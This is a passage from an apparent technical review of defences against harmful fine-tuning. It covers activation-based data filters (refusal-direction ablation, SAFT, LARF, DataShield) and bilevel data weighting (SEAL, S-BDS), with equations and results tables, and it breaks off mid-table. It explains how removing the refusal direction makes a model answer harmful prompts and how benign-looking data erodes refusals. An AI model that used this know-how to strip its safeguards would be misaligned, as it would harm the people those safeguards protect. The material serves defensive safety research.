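Scoring an example by its gradient takes a forward pass, which processes the example, and a backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change. According to Reddy and colleagues, the backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Scoring by activations needs only the forward pass and much less storage. For Llama-3-8B, a full gradient has about eight billion values, one per parameter, while each layer has only 4,096 activation values per token.

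Activations and gradients are closely related. For a weight matrix inside the model, the gradient on an example z is a sum over its tokens,

$$G(z)=\sum_t \delta_t(z)\,x_t(z)^{\top},$$

where x_t(z) is the activation that enters the matrix at token t, and δ_t(z) is the error signal that the backward pass sends back to the matrix's output. The dot product of this gradient with that of a harmful reference example h is therefore

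$$G(z)\cdot G(h)=\sum_{t,s}\big(x_t(z)\cdot x_s(h)\big)\big(\delta_t(z)\cdot\delta_s(h)\big).$$

The first factor compares activations and the second compares error signals, which depend on what the model has yet to learn. An activation score roughly keeps only the first factor. If the model already predicts a response almost perfectly, the error signals are close to zero and training on the response changes the model little, but the activations may still resemble those of a harmful answer.

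### Why activations carry a safety signal

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The activations that these filters use are the values of that total at a chosen layer and token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a simple way to find a safety signal in them. It takes the mean activation over a set of harmful prompts, μ, and the mean over a set of harmless ones, ν, and subtracts:

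$$r_i^{(l)}=\mu_i^{(l)}-\nu_i^{(l)}.$$

Each layer l and token position i yields one candidate vector, and the method keeps the candidate that works best on separate validation prompts.

To remove this direction from an activation v while the model is running, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts the part of v that lies along it:

$$v'=v-\frac{v\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r.$$

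Changing a model's activations along the refusal direction can make it answer a harmful prompt it would have refused, or refuse one it would have answered. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

Recognising harm and refusing seem to be separate steps in a chat model. The model's prompt format adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the last token of the instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the last added token cluster by whether the model refuses. Removing the added tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

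Zhang and colleagues found a similar split when they included responses. They paired 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with both complying and refusing responses and recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another separated complying responses from refusals. In the middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles. Activation filters assume that training on examples whose activations lie far in the compliance direction will shift the whole model in that direction.

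### SAFT

*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) introduces SAFT, a method for filtering datasets that mix harmless examples with openly harmful ones. SAFT looks for the harmful direction in the model's activations on the uploaded dataset itself. It has four steps.

1. Run each example through the model and record its activation at the start of the response, which separated harmful from harmless examples better than the end did. Subtract the dataset's mean from each activation to get z_i.
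2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, to find the direction of length 1 along which the activations vary most:

$$v_1=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i\cdot v)^2.$$

3. Score each example by its squared projection onto the top k such directions:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(z_i\cdot v_j)^2.$$

4. Remove every example whose score exceeds a threshold τ, and fine-tune on the rest.

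The directions need no labels, but Choi and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose k and τ.

The method assumes that harmful examples are a minority that lies far from the average. Suppose all harmless examples sit at 0 along v₁, all harmful ones sit at 1, and a fraction λ of the examples is harmful. The mean is λ, so harmless examples score λ² and harmful ones score (1 − λ)². When 10% of the examples are harmful, the scores are 0.01 and 0.81, and at 30% they are 0.09 and 0.49. At 50% the scores are equal, and above 50% the filter would remove the harmless examples first.

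Real activations separate much less cleanly. With Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30% contamination, SAFT reached an AUROC of 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. About 54% of the examples SAFT flagged were harmful, and it caught 59% of the harmful ones. It worked best with layers around the 15th and a single direction. With 16 directions, the AUROC fell to 0.58. Asking the model in words whether each example was harmful did worse than flagging examples at random. Filtering with SAFT still lowered the share of harmful answers from the fine-tuned Llama-2 models by 8 to 11 percentage points at the contamination rates Choi and colleagues tested.

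SAFT also relies on harmfulness being the main difference between examples. That is plausible for the SAFT paper's data, which consisted of single questions with answers. But a customer's dataset might mix ordinary chat with calls to external tools, and *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that average activations differ more between these two formats than between harmful and harmless requests. In such a dataset, v₁ would probably track the format. Even a dataset with no harmful examples has a direction of greatest variation, and a fixed threshold could remove the harmless examples that lie farthest along it.

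### LARF

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets harmless-looking examples that make a model less safe. It first looks for the layer that matters most for refusals by making each layer slightly stronger or weaker and counting how many prompts the model then refuses.

They count refusals on 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about how to "kill time". A safety-trained model wrongly refuses some of these, so a small change to the model can tip many of them either way. For each layer l from the 11th onwards, they multiply the weights by 1 + α and count the refusals, c⁺, then multiply them by 1 − α and count again, c⁻. The layer's sensitivity is

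$$k_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha)-c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

The layer with the highest value is the safety-sensitive layer. Li and colleagues limited changes to 20% because larger ones made many layers behave erratically.

| Model | Safety-sensitive layer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13 | 370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 310 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18 | 280 |
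| Qwen2 | 25 | 210 |
| Phi-3-mini | 21 | 150 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 16 | 140 |

For Llama 3, a sensitivity of 370 means a gap of 37 refusals at α = 0.1 or 74 at α = 0.2. For Mistral, the gap was only 14 or 28, so the choice of layer is based on fewer changed answers.

The scoring itself takes three steps.

1. Collect 100 harmful instructions, five from each of 20 categories. Pair each one with a harmful answer from a model without safety training and, separately, with a refusal.
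2. Record the activation that leaves the safety-sensitive layer at the end-of-response token, and average it over the harmful answers (r_unsafe) and over the refusals (r_safe).
3. Score each training example, with activation r_i at the same place, by the difference of two cosine similarities:

$$\text{score}_i=\cos(r_i,r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r_i,r_{\text{safe}}).$$

A high score means the model represents the example more like a harmful answer than like a refusal. The score has the same two-sided form as the gradient score of He and colleagues, who also tried an activation version. Li and colleagues found that dropping the safe side made the ranking worse.

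To check the choice of layer, they ranked the Alpaca examples using each layer from 11 to 31 and fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples each time. Layer 13 gave the highest ASR on all three safety tests. On DirectHarm4, the ASR was 52.0% for the highest-scoring examples, 25.0% for random ones and 0.75% for the lowest-scoring ones. These fine-tuning results agree with the refusal counts, which are an independent measurement.

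### DataShield

DataShield starts from the same kind of reference pairs but differs in how it picks the layer and in what it scores. For 100 harmful prompts x_i, each with a complying answer a_i and a refusal b_i, it averages the activations over all the response tokens at layer l, written h_l, and takes the mean difference between the two answers:

$$v_l=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big(h_l(x_i,a_i)-h_l(x_i,b_i)\big).$$

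This is the compliance direction. To choose the layer, Zhang and colleagues measure how cleanly the complying and refusing responses separate along it. Their compliance-aware score is

$$\mathrm{CAS}(l)=\frac{v_l^{\top}S_l^{\text{inter}}v_l}{v_l^{\top}\big(S_l^{\text{inter}}+S_l^{\text{intra}}\big)v_l}.$$

S_inter measures the spread between the two groups' averages, and S_intra the spread within each group. The ratio is the share of all variation along the direction that comes from the difference between complying and refusing, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose complying responses average 3 along the direction and refusals average 1, each with a variance of 1. Each average is 1 away from the overall mean of 2, so the score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With a variance of 0.25 in each group, the score would be 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

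Computing this score requires no trial runs with altered layers. The method selected layers 14, 14 and 19 for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, where LARF selected 13, 13 and 18. The two methods may have selected the same activations, because LARF uses the outputs of its chosen layers, which are the inputs to layers 14, 14 and 19 in its numbering, and common software also numbers activations by the layer they enter.

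The compliance shift score of a training example then compares two responses to the same prompt, the one in the dataset, y′, and the one the original model would give, y:

$$\mathrm{CSS}(x_i)=\big(h_{\hat l}(y_i')-h_{\hat l}(y_i)\big)\cdot\hat v_{\hat l}.$$

Here l̂ is the chosen layer and v̂ is the compliance direction scaled to length 1. If the dataset's answer lies at 5 along the direction and the model's own answer at 4.5, the score is 0.5. If the dataset's answer lies at 4 but the model would have hedged or declined, with an answer at 1, the score is 3. The second example ranks as riskier, although its answer is less compliant, because training on it requires a bigger change. An example that repeats the model's own answer scores zero, so the subtraction recovers some of the information the missing error signal would have provided. One of the Dolly examples that DataShield ranks highest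 answers a question about how to fool a parent into allowing a day off school, which a cautious model might decline to answer.

The score did better than LARF at both ends of the ranking. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples raised its ASR on DirectHarm4 to 91.0%, compared with 2.0% for the lowest-scoring ones. LARF's figures in the same experiment were 81.5% and 9.5%. Comparisons across papers are less reliable. For Llama 3.1 trained on 1,000 random Dolly examples, Li and colleagues report an ASR of 54.0% on this test and Zhang and colleagues report 21.5%, despite similar training settings and the same judge.

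### The last-token shortcut

Computing the shift exactly requires the model to generate its own answer to every prompt, which takes far more compute than a single forward pass. DataShield therefore replaces h(y), the activation of the model's own response, with the activation at the last token of the prompt, so one forward pass over the prompt and the dataset's response supplies both terms. The shortcut is plausible because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the last prompt token cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. Using a single token instead of a response average may add an offset, but an offset that is the same for every example doesn't change the ranking.

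To justify the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues took seven datasets that included harmful requests, harmless instructions and prompts that test for needless refusals, with both complying and refusing responses. For each set of responses, they computed the average shift and GPT-4's average rating of how fully the responses followed the user's instructions. The two averages had a correlation above 0.9 in all three models.

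The high correlation is weaker evidence for the shortcut than it appears. It compares averages over whole sets of responses, some made up of compliance and others of refusals, so any measure that separates the two would produce two distant clusters and a high correlation. For Alpaca and Dolly, the responses were stock phrases such as "Sure! Allow me to", not the answers in the datasets. A filter has to rank thousands of examples that nearly all comply, and the correlation does not measure whether the shift orders those correctly. Comparing the shortcut with the exact score on each example would be a more direct check. The fine-tuning results are better evidence that the shortcut is good enough, because they depend on the order of individual examples.

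### Persona vectors and the projection difference

DataShield's score closely resembles the projection difference in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite as one basis for their analysis. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Persona Vectors* uses them to flag training data that would strengthen unwanted traits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Like DataShield, it projects the training responses and the model's own responses onto a direction and takes the difference. DataShield applies the idea to compliance with harmful requests. A provider could score the same dataset for compliance and other traits, using a different vector for each.

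A trait's vector depends on how it is extracted, though. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) elicited traits through descriptions, dialogues and narration, and the resulting vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another. In the model Apertus-8B, steering worked best on average when the vector came from the same kind of text as the test prompts, although the results varied widely between prompts. So a compliance direction extracted from blunt harmful questions with direct answers might fit a dataset of long conversations poorly.

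### Do fine-tuned models still recognise harm?

Zhang and colleagues claim that fine-tuned models still recognise harm but comply more. To test this, they ran the DirectHarm4 prompts through Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning on harmless data, and projected the activations at the last prompt token onto the harmfulness and compliance directions. Fine-tuning barely changed the harmfulness projection but raised the compliance projection considerably, starting in the middle layers. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separate in a two-dimensional plot of the activations.

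The plots show that information about harm survives fine-tuning, but not that the model still uses it when deciding how to respond. Guo and colleagues observed that refusals recovered quickly after a little safety training, which fits the idea that the information survives but may go unused.

The rise in compliance is harder to interpret because fine-tuning moves activations in a common direction whatever the data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to have 24 different traits, one of which was refusing harmful requests, and measured how the average activation shifted on neutral prompts. In all 276 pairs, the two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, and a single shared axis made up about half the length of each shift. The copies started from a base model with no chat training, so some of the shared movement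 may come simply from learning to answer questions. Still, if a compliance direction overlaps with such an axis, activation along it would rise after almost any fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues plotted activations on DirectHarm4 after training models on the examples that LARF scored highest and lowest. In the Llama models, the lowest-scoring examples left the activations close to the original model's and the highest-scoring examples moved them far away, which suggests that the movement tracks the loss of safety. In Qwen2.5, the lowest-scoring examples also moved the activations, although the model's ASR on DirectHarm4 was only 0.25% after training on the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples. Li and colleagues attribute this movement to a mismatch between the data and what Qwen2.5 had learned before. Activations can evidently move a good deal without any loss of safety.

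Zhang and colleagues' explanation is therefore based on correlations. A more direct test would be to shift the fine-tuned model's activations back along the compliance direction and check whether refusals return without making ordinary answers worse. DataShield's usefulness as a filter does not depend on the explanation, because its ranking can predict safety erosion even if increased compliance is only part of the cause.

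### Where activation scores can fail

The choice of layer strongly affects which examples a filter removes. Li and colleagues found that the top 1,000 examples at the safety-sensitive layer overlapped little with those at other layers, while deeper layers picked increasingly similar sets. Some models may not have a good layer. *COSMIC* (2025) found that the similarity between activations for harmful and harmless prompts varied widely across layers. The similarity was unusually high in Gemma-2-27B-IT, which could make a good refusal direction very hard to find. DataShield's score would still pick the best available layer in such a model, and the defender could take a low maximum score as a warning that the signal is weak.

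A single direction also has to represent many kinds of harm. After Li and colleagues trained on LARF's top-ranked Alpaca examples, the ASR rose markedly for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, but did not change significantly for physical harm and illegal activities. Either the model's refusals in those two categories are harder to weaken, or the examples that would weaken them lie in a direction that the averaged references do not capture. An obvious remedy is to use several directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) does this to detect deception and sycophancy. It builds vectors for many personas, subtracts their average and keeps the main directions that remain. SAFT did worse with more directions, but its extra directions captured general variation in the dataset rather than categories of harm.

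The most serious doubt concerns style. Refusals are usually short, while harmful answers are usually long and often formatted as lists. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's therefore gives a direction that reflects length and layout as well as compliance. The examples that LARF ranks highest for Llama 3 fit this pattern.

| Dataset | Response tokens: highest 1,000 / average / lowest 1,000 | List-style answers per 1,000: highest / average / lowest |
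|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 354 / 138 / 47 | 516 / 276 / 4 |
| Dolly | 320 / 75 / 14 | 222 / 80 / 0 |
| Magicoder (code) | 468 / 361 / 139 | 602 / 259 / 49 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 93 / 54 / 29 | 3 / 1.5 / 0 |
| MetaMath (maths) | 352 / 181 / 60 | 28 / 7 / 1 |

The Dolly examples that DataShield ranks as safest are mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage, and one of them asks whether cats have wings. The examples it ranks as riskiest are mostly brainstorming and open questions, and they also tend to have long responses.

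Style may be part of the cause as well as a confounder. Li and colleagues suggest that long, point-by-point answers disrupt the model's habit of replying briefly to harmful prompts. He and colleagues' list-rewriting experiment supports the idea that layout alone can weaken safety. But a filter that mainly removes long, structured answers would discard the fullest explanations from a maths tutor's dataset and the longest solutions from a programming assistant's.

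The very low ASRs after training on the lowest-scoring examples may also have a simpler explanation. A model trained on 14-token answers may reply to harmful requests so briefly that a judge finds little harm. The low ASR that Wang and colleagues got from the shortest Dolly responses is consistent with this. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compare their rankings with a ranking by length alone, so how much the activations add beyond length is unknown.

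## Learning example weights with bilevel optimization

Gradient and activation scores rate each example separately, while a bilevel method learns weights for all the examples together. It searches for the weights that make the fine-tuned model best at reproducing a set of safe answers. It needs safe reference examples but no harmful ones. In principle, it can also account for interactions between examples.

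### Two nested problems

Suppose the fine-tuning dataset has N examples, z₁ to z_N, and the defender has M safe examples. Each fine-tuning example gets an adjustable number ω_i, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\sigma_i(\omega)=\frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\omega_j}}.$$

The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on the weighted data. The outer problem is to choose ω so that the resulting model has a low loss on the safe examples:

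$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);z^i_{\text{safe}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_i).$$

This is the objective that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out in *SEAL*, short for Safety-Enhanced Aligned LLM fine-tuning.

Gradient descent on ω requires knowing how the fully fine-tuned model θ* would change if one weight changed slightly. At θ*, the weighted gradients of the fine-tuning examples cancel out. If the weight on example i goes up, the minimum has to move until they cancel again, which gives

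$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \sigma_i}=-\frac1N H^{-1}g_i,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{safe}}}{\partial\sigma_i}=-\frac1N\,g_{\text{safe}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

Here g_i is the gradient of example i, g_safe is the average gradient of the safe examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted fine-tuning loss. *First-order penalty methods for bilevel optimization* (2023) gives the general formula, which contains the same inverse matrix. Without H, the expression would reduce to the dot product of g_i and g_safe, as in the one-step scores described earlier. H makes the expression depend on the rest of the dataset, because every weighted example contributes to it.

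The size of H also makes the exact solution impractical. Shen and colleagues train 6.9 million LoRA parameters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so H would have about 48 trillion entries. Some methods avoid writing out the matrix, and others differentiate through the training steps, but they all need second derivatives and too much memory for a large language model.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

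SEAL avoids second derivatives by turning the constraint into a penalty. Write L_task(ω, θ) for the weighted fine-tuning loss that the inner problem minimizes. The penalty is the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss that any model could reach on the same weighted data:

$$p(\omega,\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\omega,\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{task}}(\omega,\theta').$$

The penalty is zero when no other model fits the weighted data better, and positive otherwise. SEAL then minimizes a mixture of the safe loss and the penalty over both ω and θ:

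$$\min_{\omega,\theta}\ (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\gamma\,p(\omega,\theta),\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

Since θ is now an ordinary variable, the problem doesn't depend on how θ* changes with the example weights. A larger γ holds θ closer to a true solution of the inner problem. Shen, Xiao and Chen (2023) proved in *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* that, under certain conditions, the penalized problem recovers at least local solutions of the original one.

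The minimum inside the penalty still depends on ω. Under suitable conditions, Danskin's theorem allows this minimum to be differentiated with respect to ω while holding the minimizing model fixed. SEAL can therefore estimate the derivative using only the per-example losses of a second model that approximately minimizes the weighted loss.

### The two models

SEAL starts with two copies of the safety-trained model. The constrained model, θ, trains on the safe examples and on the weighted fine-tuning data. The task-only model, θ̂, trains on the weighted fine-tuning data alone. Each step draws one safe example and one fine-tuning example z_j and makes three updates, with step sizes β and α:

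$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\big[(1-\gamma)\nabla\ell(\theta;z_{\text{safe}})+\gamma\,\sigma_j\nabla\ell(\theta;z_j)\big]$$

$$\hat\theta\leftarrow\hat\theta-\beta\,\sigma_j\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;z_j)$$

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\alpha\big[\ell(\theta;z_j)-\ell(\hat\theta;z_j)\big]\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

The bracket in the last line is the loss gap. A large positive gap means that the constrained model fits z_j much worse than the task-only model does. Learning z_j then probably conflicts with the safe data, so the update lowers the weight of z_j. If the gap is negative, the update raises the weight.

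After this training, the defender ranks the examples by weight, keeps, for example, the top 80%, and fine-tunes the original safety-trained model on them in the ordinary way. The kept examples count equally in that final run, so the learned weights matter only for their ranking.

### One update on three examples

Suppose a dataset has three examples with equal starting weights of 1/3, and the step size α is 1. The three updates to ω together change ω_i by −σ_i times that example's gap minus the average gap, which is 0.9 here.

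| Example | Loss, constrained model | Loss, task-only model | Gap | New ω | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked maths solution | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Harmless one-word answer | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Instructions for a crime | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

The harmful example loses almost half its weight. The one-word answer gains a little even though its gap is positive, because the weights have a fixed sum and its gap is below average. Shen and colleagues used a step size of 0.004 or 0.005 for ω, so a single update in their experiments changes the weights far less than in this example.

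### Dropping the task-only model

Keeping a second copy of a large model takes a lot of memory. Shen and colleagues therefore also offer a version without it, which assumes that a large enough model could bring the loss on every fine-tuning example close to zero. The minimum inside the penalty is then about zero for any choice of weights, and the task-only loss drops out of the update:

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\alpha\,\ell(\theta;z_j)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega).$$

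This rule gives the same three examples weights of 0.51, 0.23 and 0.26, so the harmless one-word answer now ranks as riskier than the instructions for a crime. The task-only loss had served as a baseline for how hard each text is to predict. Without it, the rule treats any unpredictable text as conflicting with safety. Short answers are especially likely to be misjudged this way because they have high average losses, as Wang and colleagues found.

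Shen and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to full-parameter training, where parameters far outnumber examples. But they used the memory-saving version by default, including in the LoRA experiments. The assumption concerns the best loss a model could reach with unlimited training. A task-only model trained for two or three passes would be far from that loss, so the two versions could rank a dataset's examples quite differently.

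In the Llama 3 experiment, the penalty strength γ started at 0 and rose by 0.03 with each of three passes, so it stayed below 0.1 and the constrained model learned almost entirely from the safe data. With a penalty this weak, the memory-saving version comes close to the much simpler method of training a model on the safe data and dropping the examples it predicts worst.

### Results on a mixed dataset

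Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on RedOrca, a dataset they built for the purpose. It combines 90,000 ordinary instructions with answers from the public collection SlimOrca and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The safe dataset was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. Each selection method kept 80% of RedOrca.

Success was measured by win rate, the share of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the response from the method's model to one from a model fine-tuned on all of RedOrca. A win rate of 50% means no difference. The prompts came from HEx-PHI, from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, and from SlimOrca, which represents the user's task. The baselines for SEAL were random selection; DSIR, which favours examples whose word sequences resemble those of the safe dataset; and SafeInstr, which keeps all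 the data and adds 2–3% safety instructions.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: HH / SlimOrca / HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B: HH / SlimOrca / HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.78 / 50.80 / 56.31 | 60.00 / 55.00 / 49.97 |
| DSIR | 57.57 / 55.84 / 53.95 | 62.34 / 52.97 / 56.37 |
| SafeInstr | 57.97 / 54.22 / 64.49 | 64.38 / 53.59 / 62.85 |
| SEAL | 60.22 / 53.88 / 69.29 | 76.72 / 55.78 / 61.50 |
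| SEAL and SafeInstr | 67.19 / 53.91 / 77.28 | 76.41 / 53.75 / 64.87 |

On Llama 3, SEAL's win rate on HEx-PHI was 69.29%, against 56.31% for random selection, and it led by about 8.5 points on average over the three tests. SEAL's average gain was similar on Merlinite-7B, a derivative of Mistral-7B, though SafeInstr alone did slightly better on HEx-PHI. On the smaller Pythia-2.8B, random selection beat SEAL by one point on HEx-PHI, but SEAL kept much more of the task performance (49.53% against 41.25%).

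A win rate measures how often one model's answer is preferred to another's, so it can rise when both models refuse and one refuses more helpfully. In the example that Shen and colleagues use to explain the measure, both responses decline to help someone hack a company's database, but the losing one then mentions online tutorials. A win rate doesn't measure how many harmful prompts either model answers, as an attack success rate (ASR) does, so a result of 69.29% cannot be compared with the ASRs of other filters.

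Two features of the experiment favoured SEAL. The safe dataset and the harmless part of RedOrca both came from SlimOrca, so SEAL could do well just by telling SlimOrca text from red-teaming text. SEAL also dropped 20% of the data, which matched the roughly 20% of RedOrca that was potentially unsafe. A provider would not know that share in advance. SEAL's lowest-ranked examples include a reply that goes along with a request to train a dog to attack people, but also a harmless sentence about the headquarters of the European University Association.

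SEAL's gains nearly disappeared on a dataset without harmful examples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 49,900 examples from OpenOrca, keeping 90% of them and using a cleaned version of Alpaca as the safe dataset. SEAL's average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 1.48 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection, and random selection did better on HEx-PHI (53.48% against 52.58%). The choice of safe data may be part of the reason. Alpaca is harmless in content, but Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the original version made the same model less safe, so selecting examples that help the model fit such data may do little to preserve its refusals.

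### How much of the gain comes from training on less data

Shen and colleagues also varied the share of RedOrca that they kept when fine-tuning Merlinite. They ranked the examples with smaller models, Phi-3-mini and Pythia-2.8B, to reduce the compute needed for scoring. The table shows the rise in win rate over fine-tuning on all the data. The safety figure is the average of HH and HEx-PHI, and the task figure is for SlimOrca.

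| Selection | Safety | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | +15.2 | +2.9 |
| SEAL 20%, ranked by Pythia-2.8B | +14.5 | +4.7 |
| SEAL 20%, ranked by Phi-3-mini | +14.2 | +3.3 |
| Random 80% | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| SEAL 80%, ranked by Pythia-2.8B | +15.7 | +4.8 |
| SEAL 80%, ranked by Phi-3-mini | +19.1 | +5.8 |

When 20% of the data was kept, random selection was as safe as SEAL, even though a random fifth of RedOrca should contain more than 4,000 potentially unsafe examples. Each run made the same number of passes over its data, so the 20% runs took about a fifth as many training steps as a run on the full dataset. Less training probably explains most of the safety gain at that setting, and SEAL's ranking added only a little task performance. When 80% was kept, SEAL gained 10 to 14 points more safety than random selection, so its ranking clearly mattered.

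Anyone who can run SEAL also has a safe dataset, and could train on that alone. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with a Pythia model of about one billion parameters and fine-tuning data that was 0%, 10% or 50% unsafe. At every level, training on the safe data alone produced a slightly safer model than training on the safe data plus SEAL's selection, as measured by HEx-PHI win rate (61.25% against 58.5% at 50% unsafe). Adding the selection improved task results by 1.9 to 3.4 points, so SEAL's advantage in this test was that it recovered useful task data.

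Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, compare bilevel selection with direct mixing, which puts a share ρ of the training weight on the unfiltered task data and the rest on the safe data. They prove that bilevel selection gives a lower loss on the safe data whenever ρ exceeds

$$\rho_c=\frac{\Delta_{\text{sft}}}{\Delta_{\text{val}}+\Delta_{\text{sft}}}.$$

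Here Δ_sft is the extra loss on the safe data for the model that best fits the task data, and Δ_val is the loss that remains on the task data for the model that best fits the safe data. If Δ_sft is 0.2 and Δ_val is 0.8, direct mixing does worse once more than a fifth of the weight is on task data. The theorem assumes that one model can fit every task example perfectly, and it describes the exact optimum. The proof that gradient descent gets close to that optimum covers only a one-layer transformer. In the RedOrca experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was small. The loss on held-out SlimOrca data was 0.85 for bilevel selection, 0.88 for direct mixing with ρ = 0.5, and 0.92 for random selection.

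### Concentrated weights and medical data

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses the same nested formulation to find a single safety example for repairing a fine-tuned model, and *Two to Tango* (2026) uses it to select the safe references together with the task examples.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* that when they ran SEAL on RedOrca with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5% of the examples ended up with 42.15% of the total weight. This is hard to undo because the softmax formula makes each example's update proportional to its current weight, so weights near zero hardly move. The ranking among low-weight examples therefore remains rough, which matters because a filter that drops the bottom 20% has its cutoff among them.

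Their method, S-BDS (Scalable Bilevel Data Selection), adds an entropy term to the objective:

$$\min_{\omega,\theta}\ (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\gamma\,p(\omega,\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i\log\sigma_i.$$

The sum is lowest, at −log N, when all the weights are equal, and rises to 0 when one example has all the weight. For the three-example dataset above, it is −1.10 before the update and −1.05 after. With λ = 1, the top 5% of RedOrca examples held 13.48% of the weight instead of 42.15%. The effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be equivalent to the weighted dataset, rose from 20.62% of the dataset to 78.25%.

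Shi and colleagues then applied S-BDS to HealthCareMagic-100k, a collection of about 100,000 questions from patients with doctors' replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 27.68% of the replies as relatively safe for patients. The others included confident diagnoses and specific drug doses given without an examination. From this collection the researchers built three separate datasets:

- The safe dataset has 25,000 questions with replies that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote and clinicians checked.
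- The candidate dataset, from which the filter selects, has 20,000 rewritten but unchecked replies and 5,000 high-risk originals.
- The task dataset has 50,000 unscreened originals.

They used each method to select 80% of the candidates and fine-tuned on only those. The safe rate in the table is the share of responses that GPT-4 judged safe on PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient questions. The health score measures how well answers to HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations meet criteria written by physicians. LESS is a filter that picks examples whose gradients resemble those of the safe data.

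| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: safe rate / health score | Qwen3-8B: safe rate / health score |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 57.30% / 15.10% | 79.83% / 30.78% |
| Random selection | 62.88% / 14.58% | 81.76% / 31.23% |
| DSIR | 62.66% / 16.99% | 81.33% / 32.42% |
| LESS | 63.09% / 16.45% | 81.97% / 31.34% |
| SEAL | 64.67% / 18.85% | 82.62% / 31.32% |
| S-BDS | 69.31% / 19.04% | 85.62% / 31.78% |

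Random selection achieved almost half of S-BDS's safety gain on Llama and about a third on Qwen. SEAL beat random selection by 1.8 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen, or about eight and four answers out of 466. Shi and colleagues used a single random seed. S-BDS's lead over SEAL was larger, at 4.64 points on Llama and 3.00 on Qwen. The judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with clinicians on 88.8% of 480 sampled responses.

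This experiment favoured the filter in the same ways as the RedOrca one. High-risk examples made up 20% of the candidates, and the filter dropped 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the safe replies and the harmless candidates, so a selector could rely partly on style to separate the harmless candidates from the high-risk ones. "Safe" here means giving careful medical advice rather than refusing harmful requests.

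To train the final model, Shi and colleagues combined the clinician-checked data with the selected candidates. They drew each training example from this combined safety data with probability ρ and from the unscreened task data otherwise.

| Share of safety data, ρ | Llama-3.1-8B: safe rate / health score | Qwen3-8B: safe rate / health score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.98% / 19.94% | 69.74% / 33.46% |
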